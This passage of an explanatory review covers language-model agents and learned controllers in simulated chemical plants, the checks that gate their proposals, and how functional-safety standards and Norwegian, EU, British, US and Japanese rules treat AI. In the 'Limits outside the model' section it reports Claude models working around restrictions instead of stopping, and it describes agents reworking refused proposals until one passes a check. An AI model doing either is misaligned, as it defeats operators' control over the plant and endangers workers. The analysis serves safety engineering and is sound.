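This is a strong result for software with no training on the plant, but much of it came from the protective functions. The conventional controller, with those functions always on, also managed all 39 runs, as did a simple table of rules that switched them on when alarms sounded. The model's advantage over the table was in diagnosis. It named the true cause in all 15 dangerous runs, while the table did so in 2, which would help the people who have to repair the fault. In those runs the model also fed the plant about 19 percent less of one reactant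 than the conventional controller did, so its caution reduced production.

Alhazmi then removed the checks, and Claude Sonnet 5 still completed all 39 runs without a failure. He reasonably concludes that the good decisions were the model's own. But 39 runs are too few to show that the checks are unnecessary, because a failure rate of up to about 7 percent is still plausible.

The checks also missed what went wrong. In two of the three trips, the model took a series of steps that were each acceptable but together filled or emptied a vessel. In one of these, the plant had needed no intervention. The models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that called for no action, usually harmlessly. But each unnecessary action, like a false trip, can start an upset.

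Alhazmi's trial had no faulty sensors. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, included a pressure reading 1.2 bar too low in 5 of their 20 fault scenarios. Their simulated plant at Imperial College London makes acetone and purifies it by distillation. It has 11 automatic safety functions that the agents cannot switch off or alter. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. The researchers then compared five ways of checking an agent's proposals before they reached the plant. The table gives the number of stops for two of the four models:

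| Check on each proposal | GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | GPT-5 nano, deciding on new events | Llama 3.2 3B, deciding on new events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the command exists and is in range | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Approval by the same model in a second call | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |

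Each scenario ran only once per configuration, so a difference of one or two stops means little. The clearest gain was for the smallest model, Llama, which did much better when it had to cite evidence and follow written procedures. Approval by a second copy of the same model was the least reliable check, probably because both copies tend to make the same mistakes.

A stop in these tests is a loss of production, not an accident, because the safety functions worked. In four scenarios the condenser lost most of its cooling, and no single permitted action could keep the plant within its limits. A controlled shutdown was the right response in those scenarios, although it was scored as a failure.

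An unchecked agent could also make matters worse. When a vessel that collects liquid from the column began to leak, GPT-5 nano lowered the target level, which drained the vessel faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when no agent acted. With the simulation check, the agent reduced the feed instead and kept the plant running until the leak ended.

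Two simplifications favour the checks in this experiment. The simulation started from an exact copy of the plant, including its faults, and the safety functions read the true pressure. The false reading could therefore affect the control system and the agent, but not the checks, as if the tank's filter were given the true level of 4.3 metres. In a real plant, the simulation would start from the faulty gauge's reading.

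The simulated plant was also paused while the agent worked. With the simulation check, GPT-5 nano took about two minutes on average to make a decision, and Mistral 7B, another of the four models, took nearly seven. One pump failure stopped the plant in just under seven minutes, so the slower agent would probably have acted too late.

### When the check gets in the way

A check can also block good commands, as tests on a simulated distillation column show (Rosenthal, 2026, *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*). A language model set the column's target purities every five minutes. A program simulated the next 30 minutes and kept the last accepted target if the simulation crossed any of nine limits.

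The language model accumulated about a third as much error as conventional model-based control when moving the column to new targets far from its normal conditions, but it was about ten times worse at holding the column steady against disturbances. Rosenthal therefore recommends conventional control for routine work and a language model only where the plant needs a new plan.

The model sometimes stopped maintaining the required purity altogether. At one operating point, the check cut the worst accumulated error by more than 90%, to about twice the level typical of conventional control. Adding one line to the model's instructions was more effective than the check, stopping the behaviour in all ten repeat runs.

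In a larger set of 250 runs, the check intervened 590 times. In 534 of these, the required purity was exactly at a safety limit, so even a sensible target left no room for normal variation. The tank would have the same problem with a target of 4.5 metres. Engineers have to set the target, the limit and the margin between them together, or operators will soon want to switch the check off.

### Limits outside the model

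All these experiments assume that the agent accepts a refusal. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping when they could not finish a task, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A limit that exists only in the model's instructions therefore depends on the model's cooperation. A control system enforces the limit more firmly if it accepts only a fixed list of commands from the agent's account and that list has no command for changing a trip.

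Even a fixed list has gaps, because an agent barred from raising the feed could produce the same pressure through several permitted changes. The list therefore needs a backup trip with its own sensor, as do the valve ranges at Yokkaichi and the command limits in the drilling envelope.

Retries also need a limit. Agents in the acetone plant could make up to four proposals per decision, and the check explained each refusal. This helps an honest agent correct a mistake, but it also helps any agent find wording that passes. If a check wrongly accepts 1 bad proposal in 100, four independent tries raise the chance that one passes to about 4 in 100, and the chance could be higher if the agent uses the explanations to revise its proposals. After a second refusal, the system could leave the plant to its ordinary controls and call an operator.

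## Rules for artificial intelligence in safety functions

Researchers chose what the learning controllers and language models could change in the simulated plants. In a real plant, safety standards and law set some of those limits, which depend mostly on the software's job. Software can advise, recommending a valve setting, a maintenance date or a drilling plan that a person accepts or rejects. It can control, moving valves or machines itself within limits it cannot alter. Or it can protect, serving as the safety function that decides when to shut down a process or close a well. As of December 2026, the rules leave companies fairly free to let a learning system advise or control, but make it very hard to justify using one as the safety function.

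### Why learned models fit the standards badly

Makers of safety equipment follow IEC 61508, and companies that run process plants follow the related IEC 61511. Both standards distinguish random failures, such as a worn valve, from systematic ones, such as a design mistake that causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Engineers can calculate the rate of random failures by counting them. Software errors are systematic, and Markussen and colleagues point out that there is no agreed method for calculating how likely a serious one is.

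The standards therefore prescribe how engineers specify, write, review and test safety software, with stricter demands at each higher SIL. Engineers who follow the process may treat the chance of a software failure as negligible compared with the calculated chance of a hardware failure. Markussen and colleagues concede that this simplification can be criticised but know of nothing better.

Conventional code suits a safety trip because the logic is short. If the specification is "close the valve when two of three gauges read above 80 bar", a reviewer can check every line of code against it. A learned model has no such specification to check against. Its behaviour comes from training data, and inspecting its parameters does not show how it will respond to an unfamiliar combination of gauge readings. Some models also give different answers to the same input, so passing a test is weaker evidence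 that they will respond correctly in service.

A company could instead test the model on many emergencies. After n independent tests without a failure, the true failure probability could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, by the same arithmetic as for the operating record at Yokkaichi.

| Level | Must fail less often than | Flawless tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | about 30 |
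| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

A simulator could run 3,000 emergencies in a few days, but the result would hold only if the simulated emergencies resembled real ones, including stuck gauges and blocked pipes. Engineers would also have to run all 3,000 again whenever they retrained the model. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, says it is an open question how to verify machine-learning parts in safety-critical applications.

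### What IEC 61508 and its companions allow

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, recommends against using AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, according to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. This guidance appears to cover only AI that corrects faults in running software. A company can still use a technique listed as "not recommended" if it justifies the choice to its assessor.

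The Bureau of Indian Standards' later *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) covers AI much more fully. It is identical to the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which is informational and sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can check it. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for class III. One program can contain several classes. For example, the ordinary code libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

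The technical report also sorts AI by where it sits. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not taken from the report.

| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to decide automatically | A learned model that trips a compressor |
| A2 | In the safety system, with no automatic decisions | Diagnosis of a drifting sensor in the shutdown system |
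| B1, B2 | Only in the tools for developing the safety system | A program that drafts the code for a trip |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A learning controller whose mistakes make a trip act more often |
| D | Outside, and separated so that it has no effect | A program that predicts pump failures from copied data |

At level D, any class is acceptable under existing methods. At levels A to C, class II needs extra requirements, and there was no accepted way to use class III when the document was published. Level D is also the only level at which the model may keep learning while it runs.

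Level C matters most for learning controllers. Suppose an ordinary controller drives a vessel to its trip limit once in ten years, and the trip fails 1 time in 100. An accident then happens about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller reaches the limit once a year, the rate rises to once in 100 years, even though the trip is unchanged. The Yokkaichi controller probably belongs at level C, because a bad valve setting could push the column towards a trip. It would belong at level D only if the company could show that its limits prevented this.

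A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition handles AI by "software technology class". A 2025 draft, published for comment in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, applied the standard to class I software and, in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II software. It included no similar provision for class III software. The final wording may differ.

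TS 22440, the successor to the technical report, is behind schedule. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, its first part sets requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI, and for AI as a tool in developing safety functions. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. If the new IEC 61508 comes out first, the route for companies with class II software will depend on an unfinished document.

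According to IEC, the software part of the third edition has new requirements on regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change to check that nothing else has broken. Markussen and colleagues warn that this works poorly for AI that can give different results in identical tests. Switching off any random element in the model would make the tests repeatable, but they still would not show how far retraining had changed the model's behaviour for inputs between those tested.

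Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, expect AI to be used inside safety functions in process plants only in rare cases. This use would require steps that existing standards do not cover, such as preparing data, monitoring the input for changes and deciding when to retrain. They adapt a design from the technical report in which fixed logic limits the AI's output and a simple backup takes over if a supervisor finds the output unsafe. This is similar to the Simplex arrangement for learning controllers.

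If a simple device can recognise the danger well enough to overrule the AI, the company could use that device as the trip and leave the AI out. A learned safety function is therefore worth using only where no simple measurement shows the danger, for example when distinguishing an influx from ballooning in a well. In such cases the supervisor also has the least information for deciding when to overrule the AI.

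### Norway: goals, and a wider definition of risk

Norwegian petroleum regulations mostly state the result a company must achieve and leave the method open. Their guidelines name standards, including IEC 61508 for safety functions. A company that follows these standards can normally assume it complies, while one that chooses another method has to document that its method is at least as good. The regulations therefore neither forbid AI nor approve it in advance.

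Since 2015 the regulations have defined risk as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for the regulator, explain that companies sometimes use a narrower definition based on probabilities and consequences. This definition assumes stable, familiar processes in which past incidents are a good guide to future ones.

Suppose a conventional controller and a learned one have each run for four years without trouble. Their records alone give the same estimated failure rate, but experience with thousands of similar loops supports the estimate for the conventional controller, while the estimate for the learned one has almost no support. Under the wider definition, the learned controller therefore carries more risk. The regulations also require companies that know too little about a solution's effects to choose options that reduce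 the uncertainty. For a learned controller, that could mean a long advisory period, like the six months at Yokkaichi, or starting with a process slow enough for operators to correct.

Markussen and colleagues, in a DNV study, explain that the strict integrity requirements apply only to independent barriers, so the threshold for using AI in a control function is lower. But a control system without a safety integrity level (SIL) can be credited with, at best, about one dangerous fault in ten years. This limit also applies to software that uses AI, so the protection behind it must be able to handle faults at that rate. A manual override does not count as independent protection if it runs on the same hardware as the AI.

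Approving a learning controller may therefore require redesigning the protection around it. If a driller watches the well and closes the blowout preventer by hand, and the new software makes the well harder to follow, the company may need automatic closure with its own sensors. DNV's usual procedure for qualifying new technology is of limited help here because it was written mainly for physical components.

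Markussen and colleagues do not expect AI in safety functions soon, because the logic of these functions is simple and the extra complexity is hard to justify. They can imagine adding AI where only a person can act today. Suppose a driller fails to close the well in time in 1 of 10 cases, and a learned program that closes it automatically fails in 1 of 5. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 of 50 cases. A company that keeps 1 in 10 in its risk calculation does not depend on the program's failure rate, which it cannot prove. It still has to account for the program closing the well unnecessarily, and for drillers who wait for the program to act.

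Standards give the least attention to AI that provides advice. Markussen and colleagues found few that cover advisory or planning systems, yet advice from these systems can weaken a protection layer without acting on it directly. One of their examples is a company that uses continuous data analysis to justify testing safety equipment less often. For a device that develops a hidden fault once in 50 years, moving from yearly tests to a test every two years doubles the average probability of failure on demand, from 0.01 to 0.02. Lootz and colleagues quote the head of a large operating company who wants AI to monitor safety barriers because an AI agent could handle thousands of fixed logics at once. Such monitoring could find faults earlier, but it would do harm if operators skipped physical tests because the monitoring showed no problems.

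### The May 2025 memorandum

The regulator, Havtil, had found examples of weak risk management in AI projects, and on 21 May 2025 it wrote to operators, rig owners and onshore plants to explain how the existing rules apply. Its *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) goes through the regulations one at a time and creates no new duties.

Software that advises must give results reliable enough for the decisions they inform, and the screen must show their limitations and uncertainty. Analyses must use recognised and suitable models, which would cover a language model that drafts a drilling plan. People must be able to monitor control software and step in at all times, with enough trained staff to do so. Tests before use must include faults and accident situations as well as normal operation. Learned controllers are weak in abnormal conditions because plants have little data from them.

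The letter applies the usual requirements for reliability, robustness and independence to protective software. Fire and gas detection, emergency shutdown and process safety systems must still work independently of other systems if a company builds AI into them. Even an accurate model would fail this requirement if it received its pressure reading from the control system.

So the regulations do not rule out a learned safety function. But Havtil writes that there is limited knowledge on which to base decisions about the safe use of AI in safety-related systems, so the precautionary principle must apply. It is hard to see how a company could meet that standard today with a large neural network as the only trip on a vessel.

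Documentation may be the more immediate obstacle. A company has to keep information on its AI systems and make it available to the authorities. This may include the training data and how the model was trained, tested and validated. A company can manage this for a controller trained on its own simulator, but a buyer of a general language model may be unable to get such information from the supplier, even for a tool that only gives advice.

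### The European Union

Most duties in the EU's AI Act (2024), including risk management, data quality, documentation and testing before use, apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes safety components in the supply of gas. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, if an outside body has to assess the product. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

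It is uncertain how widely the EU AI Act's high-risk rules will apply. Markussen and colleagues read "safety component" broadly, because the definition includes parts whose failure endangers people or property. On that reading, a machine-learning controller that could interrupt gas deliveries to the EU is high-risk. Norway's own regulations contain few requirements for systems that matter only to production, so the Act would be stricter here. The Act's preamble supports a narrower reading, in which safety components protect the infrastructure directly but are not needed for it to function. A machine-learning system that shuts down equipment when it detects a leak would then be a safety component, but an ordinary machine-learning controller would not. Lootz and colleagues expect AI in the offshore industry to count as high-risk in general.

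The Act exempts from the high-risk duties some systems in the listed uses that perform a narrow procedural task, prepare an assessment or improve work that a person has already completed. Markussen and colleagues therefore place advisory, planning and monitoring software in a grey area. A system can lose the exemption if its purpose changes. If a company lets maintenance advisory software start closing export valves, and the new purpose is high-risk, all the high-risk duties apply.

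Inspection robots illustrate the product route. Markussen and colleagues note that the Act's list of product laws includes those on machinery and on equipment for explosive atmospheres. A robot's explosion certificate does not by itself make its navigation software high-risk, because that software does not keep the robot from igniting gas. A learned detector that stops the robot's arm before it hits somebody is much more likely to count as high-risk.

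The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is debatable whether this includes a model that engineers train once and then freeze. The regulation excludes mobile offshore units and the machinery on board, so it would apply to a robot in a refinery but not to one on a floating drilling rig.

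### Britain, the United States and Japan

British offshore law resembles Norway's. After Piper Alpha, Britain required companies to write a safety case, a document showing that they have identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable. HSE must accept it before an installation can operate. A company could in principle use a learned safety function, but it would have to persuade HSE that the function was as good as a conventional trip, for which HSE's benchmark is IEC 61511.

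US offshore rules specify more of the equipment, for example by requiring two-handed operation of critical functions on a blowout preventer's control panels. They also incorporate industry standards, which makes those standards binding. A company may use an alternative if the regulator, BSEE, agrees that it is at least as safe. Learning software that advises a driller needs no such approval unless it replaces something the rules require, but a learned program used in place of a required shutdown device would need it. Since November 2011 companies have also had to run a safety management system, which is goal-based and covers changes such as new control software.

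Three Japanese government bodies published guidelines on assessing the reliability of AI in plant safety in 2020 and revised them in 2021. Under the guidelines, a company first states what the plant needs, then what the AI has to deliver to meet that need, and finally what this requires of the data and the model. For example, if the danger is a missed thin spot in a pipe, the share of thin spots the software misses matters more than its average accuracy. The guidelines discuss five applications: predicting pipe thinning, inspecting pipes from images, diagnosing worn equipment, detecting early signs of abnormal operation, and optimising operation. All five involve advice or control, and none replaces a trip.

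### Goals or fixed rules

The best argument for goal-based rules is that detailed standards are slow to update. The current IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and its successor will arrive about 17 years later, before its main companion document on AI is finished. A detailed AI rule written in 2010 would have missed both learned valve controllers and language models, whereas Norway, with its goal-based rules, could cover them with a letter. Lootz and colleagues cite a 2013 evaluation that found the Norwegian system had coped well with major technological change. However, they work for the body that runs the system, and the evaluation predates the AI they discuss.

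Goal-based rules also leave room for delay. Equinor used drilling software on working rigs for years without the required qualification, while the regulator, Havtil, repeatedly asked the company to clarify its criteria. Havtil writes that it often meets decision makers who know little about how the rules apply to AI. Each company has to translate the goals into its own tests, and Markussen and colleagues want the industry to write common guidelines so that companies don't each repeat this work.

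Fixed rules are easier to check, but a company can satisfy them and still be unsafe. The mandatory weekly tests on Deepwater Horizon could not reveal the reversed coil, and the rules did not require a deadman system. A list of approved AI uses would also leave something out, especially because AI changes faster than blowout preventers do.

Fixed rules make the most sense where the software provides the protection or where limits on the software do. Advisory tools vary too much for a fixed list of requirements, but a goal such as "show the uncertainty" can apply to both a pump monitor and a drilling plan. For a controller, rules requiring limits outside the learned software and a trip with its own sensor and valve would provide most of the protection needed. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether a trip has its own sensor, but judging whether a learned model is good enough to replace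 the trip could take months, and the judgment might not hold after the model is retrained.
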